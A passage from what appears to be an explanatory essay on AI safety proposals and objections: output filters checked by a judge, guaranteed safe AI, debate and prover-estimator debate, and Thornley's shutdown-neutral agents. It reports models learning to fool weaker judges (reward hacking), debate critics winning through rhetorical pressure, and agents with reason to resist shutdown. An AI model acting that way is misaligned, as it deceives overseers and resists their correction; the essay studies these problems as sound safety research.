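F(i) = M(i) if J(i, M(i)) = 1, and otherwise F(i) = a default output that the judge is known to accept.

In both cases the judge accepts F(i), so F is aligned by the judge's standard on every input. Nobody has to understand M, which could be malicious, as long as it always stops and can affect the world only through the filter. Each input takes one run of M and one run of the judge. The undecidability objection doesn't apply to F, because the proof covers only this construction and doesn't require a procedure that decides whether any given program is aligned.

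### What checkability costs

Checking every input is infeasible for a system like a chatbot. Ten characters of plain text take up 80 bits, which allows about 1.2 × 10^24 possible inputs. Testing a billion of them per second would take around 38 million years. For a prompt of 1,000 characters, the number of possible inputs has more than 2,400 digits. Melo and colleagues mention that some networks can be checked by regions of inputs that the network treats in the same simple way, but they don't show that this would work at the scale of a language model.

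The filter avoids this drawback but can make the system less useful, since a system that gives the default answer to everything still passes the test. How often the system gives the default answer depends on how good the original model is, which the proof doesn't cover.

An agent may never produce a final output to judge, because it calls a language model repeatedly in an outer loop that may have no limit. Each call to the model does finish, since developers cap the number of tokens it can write. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole agent to stop. They also suggest subtracting a growing time penalty from the agent's reward, but this is a weaker safeguard because it works only if the agent actually pursues that reward. If the judge looks at each step separately, a series of acceptable steps may still add up to something unacceptable, much as a quantilizer's bound can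 fail over repeated decisions.

The largest drawback is that the judge function must already be correct. If the judge accepts a harmful output, the filter will pass that output on, and the system will still count as aligned. Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty and that decidability is only a starting point.

The judge can also face an undecidable problem. Suppose the AI's outputs are themselves programs, and the judge must decide exactly which of them would do harm if run without a time limit. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can do this for every program. The judge can instead reject every program that doesn't come with a proof of safety, but it will then reject many safe ones.

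### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and systems that rewrite themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) tries to extend the objection to systems like these. The first part of the argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether the statement is true in all finite structures. A *finite structure* is a finite collection of objects with some relations between them, such as a set of computers and a list of which ones are connected.

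This result also follows from the halting problem. For any program, one can write a statement that describes a complete run, ending when the program stops. Some finite structure satisfies this statement if and only if the program stops. So the statement's negation is true in every finite structure exactly when the program never stops.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that restricting AI to finite machines that halt only moves the difficulty elsewhere. A self-modifying AI might turn into any of infinitely many finite configurations, and a guarantee would have to cover them all. But Gumbau Mezquita also concedes that certifying "any specific, fixed finite structure is decidable, by exhaustive search", and Melo and colleagues need only this for their check. Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows that no single procedure covers all finite systems, but it doesn't prevent anyone from checking a given one.

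The extension doesn't rule out proofs that cover every size. If a developer sets a maximum size, there are finitely many configurations, so exhaustive search again works in principle. Without a maximum, the theorem still applies only to procedures that must handle every statement. Programmers can prove that a particular sorting routine works on lists of any length, and a particular safety property might have a similar proof.

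Gumbau Mezquita also argues that checking even one finite system can take too long. Chess, for example, has around 10^44 positions, so a perfect analysis exists in principle, but nobody could carry it out by going through them all. This is a fair objection to exhaustive search, but it is different from undecidability, and the paper notes that it concerns worst cases and does not make every specification intractable. It affects the filter only if the judge itself is slow.

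The second part of the extension deals with self-modification, modelled as a rule that turns each program into its next version. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for certain rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the current and next versions are both safe or both unsafe. Rice's theorem applies because whether a rewrite preserves safety in this sense is a property of the program's behaviour.

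The proof depends on two conditions that a designer could avoid meeting. The first is that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, which a designer can prevent. The second is that the rule gives equivalent results for any two programs that behave alike, however different their code. Real systems that edit their own code may well not meet this second condition.

Suppose an AI rewrites its model every day but cannot alter the output filter or the step limit around it. Every version of the whole system then satisfies the judge for the same reason the first did, even if the system never stops changing. Gumbau Mezquita grants that limiting the permitted rewrites can take a system outside the theorem, though the system loses some capacity for self-improvement, but also claims that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have lasting certification. The example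 shows that this doesn't follow. Even when a rule meets both conditions, the theorem only rules out a method that works for all programs, so one particular series of versions might still have a proof.

Another theorem in the paper does apply to something developers do, which is to approve a system if everything in a finite sample of its behaviour is correct. For any checker that looks only at such a sample, some system behaves well on the sample and badly elsewhere. A checker that reads the code can avoid this limitation. For example, a short program that always returns zero is easy to verify for infinitely many inputs.

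| Proposal | Does the extension apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier for AI systems of every size and design | Yes | It would need a correct answer in every case |
| Certifying an AI by tests alone, when its possible inputs are unlimited | Yes | The AI may misbehave on inputs that nobody tested |
| Predicting whether unrestricted rewriting will keep any given program safe | Yes, if the rewriting rule meets both conditions | Rice's theorem covers the preservation of safety |
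| Checking one fixed system with inputs of a fixed length | No | Exhaustive search gives an answer, though perhaps far too slowly |
| An AI that rewrites itself behind a filter it can't alter | No | The rewriting never makes the whole system unsafe by the judge's standard |

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious plans for checkable AI are called *guaranteed safe AI*. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines them by three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to.

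Rejecting this plan because of Rice's theorem would be a false dismissal, because the plan doesn't require an answer about every possible program. The verifier can check individual outputs, and the operator can refuse any output that comes without a proof.

The plan also avoids Gumbau Mezquita's objection that an AI able to supervise a general AI must itself be general and so need its own supervisor. Finding a proof may take great intelligence, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check one. People could inspect a program that short.

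The plan's better-known critics don't rely on computability theory. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by a supporter who helped to release the position paper, names two critiques as the most substantive. The first, Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that engineers have known the practical limits of formal verification for decades, and that we should be very sceptical of promises of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. In the second, a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says of the problem that the plan has "just moved it around a bit". The plan's supporters still have to show that the world model matches the world, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time working out directly which threats to worry about.

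Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. Even if the proof is flawless, the guarantee for n steps in the real world is then only (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a thousand, the guarantee is about 90% for 100 steps, 37% for 1,000 steps and less than 0.01% for 10,000. Dalrymple and colleagues propose deploying the AI for limited periods, watching for signs that the model is wrong, and keeping a trustworthy backup system ready. Verifying the AI again after each period would help only if someone had also corrected or rechecked the model.

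They give several answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model yields a weaker guarantee instead of a false one. Because human behaviour is especially hard to predict, the model can allow for a range of possible human actions, and the AI must be safe under all of them. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, accurate world models must be possible. This last answer seems weak, because an AI might need to understand only one route to causing harm, while the verifier's model has to cover all of them in a form that people can audit.

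Dalrymple and colleagues' strongest answer is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reply to someone who thinks ordinary testing avoids the problem, but it doesn't show that the resulting guarantee will be strong enough to rely on. They mention formally verified systems that attackers have broken into by exploiting the physical hardware, which the proofs did not cover.

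The specification raises the same problem as Melo and colleagues' judge function. Dalrymple and colleagues think it is feasible to specify a machine that nobody can log into without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens. A chatbot that never gives harmful advice is much harder to specify, because whether advice causes harm depends on countless facts about the person and the world. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that an easily measured substitute for harm would be subject to Goodhart's law.

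### Proofs about real software

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that proving even fairly simple properties of software took highly specialised labour, and they hoped AI could do much of it. For example, engineers spent about 20 person-years producing a machine-checked proof that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification.

The seL4 proof is good evidence against the claim that undecidability makes verification futile. The engineers only had to verify seL4, and they found and fixed bugs in it as they did so. An engineer who can change a program until it can be verified has an easier task than the universal checker in Rice's theorem, which must work on any program.

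The seL4 proof is a long way from a proof of alignment. Its specification sets out exactly what each operation of the system should do, and the proof needs no model of human behaviour. seL4 is also ordinary code that an engineer can read and repair line by line, whereas a neural network's behaviour comes from a huge number of learned values. Similar proofs could make the software around an AI, such as an output filter or a proof checker, much more secure, but they don't supply a correct judge function for the filter or an accurate world model for the proofs being checked.

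## "Debate fails to hidden errors": a partial escape

When nobody can write a correct judge function, people have to judge the outputs themselves, and many outputs are too complex for a person to check. *Debate* is a family of proposals in which a second AI helps the human judge by looking for mistakes in the first one's work. The standard objection is that a dishonest AI can hide an error so well that its opponent never finds it. Prover-estimator debate, a variant from 2025, escapes one version of this objection but not another.

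### How debate should work

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. One AI answers a question, and another, often a copy of the same model, argues that the answer is wrong. A person reads the exchange and picks a winner. Training then rewards the winner and penalises the loser. If exposing a lie is easier than maintaining it, training should favour honest answers.

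Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from software. One AI has written a large change to a program, and a second AI objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces through the function to defend it, and the second replies that one step calls a library that doesn't behave as claimed. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second answers that the live system runs a different version. The judge can now check which version is running without understanding the rest of the code.

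In this *recursive* debate, the debaters split a claim into subclaims, choose one, split that, and repeat until they reach something a person can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, explains why researchers want this. Suppose an AI's argument has 1,000 steps, and a person would need 1,000 smaller steps to follow each one. The full argument then has a million steps, but a debate that expands only one of the AI's steps covers about 2,000.

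Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that recursive debate lets a judge with little computing time settle problems far too hard for it to solve alone. Their proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, which could always find a false subclaim, but real AI systems can't always do this.

### The error that neither side could find

*Debate update* (Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, 2020) reports experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of human judges, who had passed a test of critical reasoning but had missed at least one easy physics question. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could make a vague statement and later claim to have meant whatever was convenient. Under a new rule, the opponent could question a copy of the debater saved at the moment of the statement, which wouldn't know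 what had been said since. In these experiments, a teammate stood in for the copy.

They found no rule that stopped the last trick, the *obfuscated argument*. This is a long argument for a false conclusion, built so that both debaters know it contains an error but neither knows where.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody has publicly found the two primes, but a quick test can show that a number is composite (not prime) without finding its factors. The honest debater runs this test and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors, picks a number X, and argues:

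1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor greater than X.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't always tell which one to attack. Otherwise it could keep narrowing the range until it found a factor, which is too hard. If the debate continues, the dishonest debater keeps splitting the range until the judge is looking at a tiny range that almost certainly contains no factor.

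The dishonest debater can also copy the honest debater's complaint and say that some step in the proof about the test must be wrong, though it can't tell which. The judge sees two long arguments, each with an opponent who insists it contains an error somewhere. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is right, and so is nearly every step in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would cause trouble in practice. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that errors in the proof would be much easier to find than factors of RSA-2048, so failing to find an error is stronger evidence than failing to find factors. They were more worried about the physics debates, where they saw no such difference between the two sides' arguments.

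They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and argues for both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The debater can then support each claim with another pair, built in the same way from a new statement, and the bottom row will still contain only one false claim. After ten rounds that row has 2^10 = 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks one at random will catch the lie about once in a thousand debates.

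The usual form of the objection therefore applies only if the honest debater must point to the false step to win. A judge might try to avoid the problem by distrusting every long argument that a single error would invalidate. Barnes and Christiano thought this would also reject many honest arguments. In one honest physics argument, the debaters had around 30 steps after expanding less than half of them, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. If an argument has 60 independent steps and the judge is 99% sure of each, the judge should be only about 55% sure that they all hold. Barnes and Christiano expected the same problem in amplification, a related proposal that builds hard answers out of easier ones.

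Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras had already found one way around the problem in 2024 by giving up recursion. The first debater writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, so an opponent with similar computing power can read all of it and find the bad step. The drawback is that the first debater has to write all million steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores another idea, in which the second debater may set the first a subproblem similar to its own, with an answer the second has secretly planted. If the first debater can't solve it, the judge has reason to doubt that it can solve its own. This works only for some kinds of problem.

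### Prover-estimator debate, step by step

Prover-estimator debate keeps the recursion but changes what each AI does. The *prover* gives the answer and argues for it, and the *estimator* only assigns probabilities.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is right. The prover receives a small payment in proportion to this probability.
2. The prover states whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into subclaims.
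3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
4. The protocol works out what these new probabilities imply for the current claim and compares the result with the estimator's earlier probability for it. The prover gains if it predicted the direction of the difference and loses if it got the direction wrong.
5. The prover picks one subclaim to pursue, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with that as the claim.
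6. After the last split, the prover makes the same kind of prediction about the remaining claim. A person then judges that claim directly, and the protocol compares the verdict with the estimator's probability.

Let p be the estimator's probability for the current claim and m the probability that its figures for the subclaims imply. The prover's average reward in round k is

r^k × s × (m − p),

where s is +1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high", and 0 if it said "about right". The estimator's reward is the same amount with the sign reversed. The rounds count down to 0 and r is less than 1, so the stakes grow by a factor of 1/r each round and reach 1 in the last, when the person's verdict takes the place of m. With d splits, the payment in step 1 is at most r^(d+1), smaller than any later stake.

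In earlier forms of recursive debate, the critic chose which subclaim to attack, so it had to know where the error was. Here the prover chooses the subclaim.

### Why the estimator need not find the error

Suppose the prover claims that RSA-2048 is prime. It divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges, each equally likely to contain it, and claims that each range contains no factor. Nine of these subclaims are true and one is false, but neither AI knows which one is false.

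The estimator has run the quick test, which shows that the main claim is false, so it gives that claim a probability of zero. It gives each subclaim a probability of 90%, but gives the tenth a probability of zero if the first nine are true. These probabilities also imply that the main claim is false, so they are consistent with the estimator's first answer and the prover gains nothing.

The prover must now pick a range and bet on which way the 90% is wrong. If a person could judge that subclaim right away, "too low" would gain the prover 0.1 nine times in ten and lose it 0.9 the other time:

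0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

"Too high" also averages zero. To do better, the prover would have to know something the estimator doesn't about where the factor is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works for any way of hiding errors. For every strategy the prover might use, some estimator produces probabilities that the prover can't, on average, tell apart from the truth. Their proof builds this estimator by repeatedly adjusting its probabilities to remove any difference from the truth that the prover can detect. The number of adjustments is limited, so the finished estimator is not enormously larger than the prover.

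Nobody can carry out this construction, because each correction uses the true answers. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but training has to find it another way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the estimator's effort as comparable to the prover's. That description is generous, because their upper bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a split. With seven subclaims, that factor alone is about two million.

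### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem has two halves. *Soundness* means that false claims do not win. If the prover answers a share c of questions correctly, a suitable estimator can hold its average reward to at most

c × r^(d+1) + η,

where η is an allowance that the estimator can shrink by using more computing power. *Completeness* means that true claims can win. A prover that is right, knows the answer to every subclaim and makes a stable argument earns at least r^(d+1) on average, even against an estimator with unlimited computing power.

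So a prover that is right 60% of the time earns at most about 60% of what an always-right prover can earn, and training should push it towards the truth. This holds on average, so the judge may still get individual debates wrong.

An argument is *stable* when small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the main claim. It is ρ-stable if errors of up to ε in the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims change the main claim's probability by at most ρ × ε. The protocol sets r = 1/ρ, so the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round.

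Without stability, a dishonest estimator could spread a lie across many subclaims so that the error in each is hard to notice. Suppose an honest prover offers seven true subclaims, and the estimator wants to cast doubt on the main claim while staying close to the truth on each subclaim. The table gives the resulting probability of the main claim when it needs only a majority of the seven and when it needs all of them. The worst case is the lowest probability the estimator can reach by choosing whether the subclaims fail together or separately.

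| Probability given to each subclaim | Majority, independent | Majority, worst case | All seven, independent | All seven, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.7% | 82.5% | 48% | 30% |
| 80% | 97% | 65% | 21% | 0% |

If the subclaims are independent, the estimator's errors barely affect the majority argument but ruin the argument that needs all seven. But the estimator doesn't have to treat them as independent. It can assign a 17.5% chance to some group of four failing together, with every group of four equally likely. Each subclaim is then false with probability 17.5% × 4/7 = 10%, as in the top row, and the majority fails 17.5% of the time. A ten-point error on each subclaim produces a 17.5-point error on the main claim, so ρ is 1.75. For the argument that needs all seven, ρ is 7.

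The growing stakes cancel out this dilution. Suppose the estimator assigns only 30% probability to a true main claim, an error of 0.7. With ρ = 1.75, it must either contradict itself at once or be wrong by at least 0.7/1.75 = 0.4 about some subclaim, which the prover then picks. At the next split the error can shrink to about 0.23, but the stake grows by a factor of 1.75 at each split, so the amount the estimator stands to lose stays the same. Eventually it contradicts itself or a person overrules it, and it loses ρ times what it saved on the payment in step 1.

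A large ρ makes the theorem much less useful. With five splits, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is about 1/29 of the final stake if ρ is 1.75, but 1/117,649 if ρ is 7. Noise in training would swamp a reward that small. There are only 7^5 = 16,807 claims at the bottom of such an argument, so checking them at random would find an error more often than that.

Some arguments are naturally stable. Researchers who combine the results of many studies often drop each one in turn to see whether the conclusion survives. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show how to make a fragile argument stable by collecting many independent pieces of evidence for each claim and taking a majority vote. But the evidence has to be independent, and the protocol doesn't check this. A dishonest prover could present seven reports that all rely on the same bad measurement. Only completeness requires stability, but if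 somebody uses voting to get it, soundness depends on independence too.

### An error in the proof of the escape

The first preprint, from June 2025, defined stability incorrectly, which affected its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the error. The old definition considered only estimators whose probability for each subclaim stays close to the truth however the earlier subclaims turn out, so it left out the estimator in the table that makes four subclaims fail together. Under this definition, a majority of seven looks extremely safe because ten-point errors shift the main claim's probability by only 0.3 points, but a dishonest estimator can shift it by 17.5 points.

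The soundness half of the theorem doesn't use stability, so the mistake affected only the guarantee that true claims can win. But it went uncorrected for about a year in a paper that people were already discussing as an answer to a well-known objection. Anyone who accepted the first version of the theorem trusted an escape without checking its condition, just as physicists who accepted von Neumann's proof had trusted an objection. A claimed escape needs as much checking as an objection, but people who hope the proposal will work may be the least inclined to check it.

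### Which objection did it escape?

The discussion began before the correction, in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a plain-language account of the protocol. Barnes was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's mind about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. She thought the protocol didn't solve the examples in the 2020 post and that the paper's title was a bit misleading. She expected the title to change, but the July 2026 version still has it.

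Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on debate, asked Barnes why she wasn't more persuaded. He suggested that she might have known all along that obfuscation threatens only completeness, though the result should still be news to most people who had heard of the problem. Or she might doubt the soundness half, because the existence of a small estimator might be too weak a result to matter in practice. Barnes answered that she had always thought of obfuscation as a completeness problem. The 2020 post was about how to distinguish certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and it did not deny that a judge could get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

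Irving had already agreed with her first comment. He and Brown-Cohen had written in their account that the need for stability went back to Barnes's post. They also wrote that they hadn't settled whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. The two sides agreed on nearly all the facts but were partly discussing different versions of the objection.

| Version of the objection | Condition | Is it true of prover-estimator debate? |
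|---|---|---|
| False answers win because nobody can find the error | The honest side must locate the error to win | No |
| True answers lose because their arguments look obfuscated | Some true answers have only long, fragile arguments, and the protocol can't tell these from obfuscated ones | Yes |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the problem in the first way, as a dishonest debater forcing an honest one to do an impossible computation. A critic who rejects their protocol because "the honest side will never find the error" makes a false dismissal. In terms of the four outcomes in the section on when objections carry over, the protocol escapes this objection, but Barnes's objection of the same name carries over.

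Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a judge who rejects every answer never accepts a false one. Prover-estimator debate also lets a class of true answers win without anyone writing out the whole argument. How useful this is depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody has measured. Barnes thought that the honest debaters in her experiments might have found more stable arguments with better tactics, but also that counterexamples were easy to find. She would like a protocol that can detect when the debaters would know which part of an argument contained a flaw if there were one. Such a protocol could accept some long, fragile arguments that prover-estimator debate has to reject.

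Readers also raised two remaining objections in the comments. One asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the protocol needs the two to be similar, for instance copies of one model, with the estimator able to see the prover's thoughts or context. If the prover is much stronger, the guarantee fails. Another reader, Charlie Steiner, asked about human judges with a consistent bias, such as rating cheerful claims as more probable. Irving called this a big issue and noted that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes, which is a worrying bias in people judging AI-written safety research.

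Later theoretical work has built on the protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes a new protocol and credits the earlier one with progress on obfuscated arguments.

### What experiments have found

Most debate experiments provide little evidence about hidden errors. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reported encouraging results with human debaters, but acknowledged that the debaters might have missed strong dishonest strategies. Irving thinks follow-up studies since 2020 have generally been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes wants experiments with well-trained judges and a high standard of success, such as getting the right answer almost every time, rather than just beating a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

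Recent studies suggest that whether debate helps depends on the judge. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer without an opponent. In tests on code, logic and mathematics, debate did better as long as the weaker judge was above a certain level of ability. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested human and AI judges on debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries and reached the conclusion stated in its title. If that result holds more widely, experiments with weak AI judges may underestimate how much debate can help people.

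In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt to train AI systems with prover-estimator debate. They used small language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages of text, with larger commercial models in place of the human judge. The training didn't work. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed and mostly lost. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims strayed from the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability of about 50%.

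Guan and Hou write that this doesn't refute the protocol, and that they never got as far as testing obfuscation. They attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and how language models learn, not merely to scale. That conclusion seems premature, because models that can't write coherent subclaims can't really play the game. But the result does bear on the second half of Pfau's question, because the theorem guarantees that a good estimator exists and this training method hasn't produced one so far.

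Training with a simpler kind of debate has worked better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics with a weaker model as the judge. In one version, the judge read the solution alone. In the other, a critic first wrote a short attack on the solution, without splitting it into subclaims. Without the critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With the critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed close to that. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the true answers.

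The critic could write at most 150 words. In early runs without a limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, whether or not the solution was right. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a summary of the work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that even with the limit, the critic used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the solution for its "catastrophic" flaws. They also worry that the limit may prevent a critic from explaining a real but subtle mistake. The critic in this protocol still wins by persuading the judge that it has found an error, so the condition of the original objection holds. But competition problems have fairly short solutions, and a critic can usually read every line, so errors are hard to hide.

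## "Incoherent agents can be exploited": an objection that assumes what the variant denies

Output filters and debates can both let a bad answer through, so people also want to be able to switch an AI off. A capable agent might resist, because running longer usually helps it achieve its goal, whatever that goal is. Elliott Thornley, a researcher at MIT, proposes training agents to have no preference about when they stop. The standard objection is that such an agent has incoherent preferences, so a trader could lead it into a sure loss. This objection fails if the agent takes into account the options it has already turned down, but critics have since raised better objections.

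### The shutdown problem

The *shutdown problem* is to design an agent that shuts down when people tell it to, doesn't try to prevent or cause that order, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The obvious solutions are to train the agent to do what people want in general, or at least never to resist shutdown. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, expects developers to try both but worries that both could fail, because they depend on complicated human preferences. An agent trained never to resist, for example, must learn that it may avoid early shutdown by pleasing its user but not by manipulating them. Thornley wants a simpler third line of defence that works even if the agent has learned the wrong goals.

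The difficulty comes from *complete* preferences, which rank every pair of options as better, worse or exactly equal. Suppose an agent with complete preferences wants paperclips, and ranks stopping today with 5 paperclips exactly equal to stopping tomorrow with 8. If tomorrow's total rises to 9, the agent prefers tomorrow and has a reason to resist shutdown today. If today's total rises to 6, it has a reason to get itself switched off today. Nate Soares and colleagues, and later Thornley, proved theorems showing that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will rarely be neutral about when they stop. Both theorems assume complete preferences, an assumption Thornley's proposal drops.

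Preferences with gaps are fairly common. You might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, although you prefer mint with chips to plain mint. If you had ranked pistachio and mint exactly equal, you would prefer the mint with chips to the pistachio. Thornley calls a lack of preference that remains after such an improvement a *preferential gap*, and preferences that contain one are *incomplete*.

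Thornley wants agents to have a gap between every pair of possible "lives" of different lengths, and ordinary preferences between lives of the same length. He calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. The gaps are unlimited, so no number of extra paperclips makes the agent prefer a longer life to a shorter one. He defines "preference" purely by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X, and lacks a preference between them if it picks at random.

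### How a gap leads to allowing shutdown

Thornley argues that an agent that picks at random between short and long lives would not therefore resist shutdown half the time, because an agent in the real world cannot choose its lifespan outright. A competent agent assigns some probability to every lifespan whatever it does, so resisting shutdown only makes a long life more likely.

He then assumes that competent agents won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes they have no preference between. For example, if an ice cream shop picks your flavour by spinning a wheel, and you have no preference between any of the flavours on it, you won't bribe the server to bias the spin. Combined with POST, this assumption gives *neutrality*, meaning the agent never gives anything up to change the probabilities of different running times.

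Thornley's example is an agent that only wants paperclips and knows that people want to switch it off. Resisting costs it one paperclip.

| Action | Chance of stopping early | Paperclips if it stops early | Paperclips if it stops late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises its average score resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the two actions at each length separately, finds that allowing shutdown scores higher at both lengths (1 against 0, and 3 against 2), and so allows it, even though it has a goal nobody wanted it to have.

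### The money pump

The standard objection is that agents without complete and consistent preferences can be exploited, and that advanced agents won't leave themselves open to exploitation. If so, either nobody could build an advanced agent that satisfies POST, or such an agent would soon stop satisfying it.

People who make this objection often cite "coherence theorems". Thornley's *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) examines the usual candidates and finds that none supports the claim. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns agents that maximise *expected utility*, a probability-weighted average of how much they value each outcome. It states that an agent can be described this way if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. Completeness is one of them, and the theorem isn't about losses. The Complete Class Theorem does deal with losing strategies,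 but it assumes that preferences are complete, so anyone who uses it against Thornley's proposal is assuming what the proposal denies.

The objection doesn't need a theorem, because it can use a direct argument called a *money pump*, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested and Johan Gustafsson later developed. Suppose an agent has a gap between a Fabergé egg (A) and a long-lost wedding album (B), meaning that it can't rank them. The agent prefers the egg plus a dollar (A+) to the egg alone, but still can't rank A+ against B.

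1. The agent holds A+, and a trader offers B. The agent has no preference, so it may swap.
2. The agent now holds B, and the trader offers A. Again it has no preference, so it may swap.

If it makes both swaps, it ends up with the egg and loses a dollar for nothing, although it knew about both offers from the start. An agent that flips a fair coin each time will do this in a quarter of cases. The trader can repeat this for as long as the gap stays open. Under POST the gaps never close, so an agent that behaved like this could lose everything it had.

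### Remembering what it turned down

The objection assumes that at the second swap, the agent compares only the options still on offer, A and B, and ignores A+, which it has already given up. Its preferences don't force it to make the swap, because it is equally free to keep the album.

Thornley suggests that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up A+ for the album (B), the agent can't accept A, so it keeps the album. It might also have kept A+ in the first place. Either way, it avoids the loss and still has no preference between the egg and the album.

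Thornley proves that the rule never makes the agent act against its own preferences if those preferences are transitive (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z), it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down X earlier and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule could make it act against its preferences only by forbidding Y, because Y is worse than X, and leaving Z, which is worse than Y. But then Z is also worse than X by transitivity, and an agent that looked ahead would not have turned X down.

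Without the assumption about foresight, the rule can forbid every available option. Suppose the agent swaps A+ for the album, thieves unexpectedly steal the album, and the agent must then choose between the egg alone and nothing. Both are worse than A+, so the rule forbids both.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) has a more careful rule, which uses the past only to break ties between plans that are acceptable now, so it never requires the agent to act against its current preferences. Petersen proves that agents which follow the rule avoid both losses that their preferences would force on them and losses that their preferences would merely permit, such as those from the money pump. This also holds under uncertainty if the agents plan by working backwards from the end. Without the tie-breaker, working backwards isn't always enough, because it compares options only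 at the point where the agent meets them.

Gustafsson argues that it is irrational for a preference between two options to depend on what happened in the past. Thornley replies that this hardly matters to an engineer. The objection was supposed to show that advanced agents won't have incomplete preferences, but an agent that can stick to a plan has no need to get rid of them, even if Gustafsson is right about rationality. Thornley's reply seems right, so rejecting Thornley's proposal because of the money pump is a false dismissal, provided that developers can train the agent to stick to a plan.

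### Would the agent gain by filling the gaps?

John Wentworth and David Lorell made the critics' best reply in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They argue that an agent with incomplete preferences can gain by completing them, so it has a reason to change even if nobody exploits it.

Such a gain can arise as follows. On half of all days, the agent starts with the egg (A), and someone offers to swap it for the album plus a dollar (B+). On the other days, it starts with the album (B), and someone offers A+. The agent can't rank either offer against what it already has.

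| Policy | Ends with A | Ends with A+ | Ends with B | Ends with B+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep what it has | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Choose at random | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Accept both swaps | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

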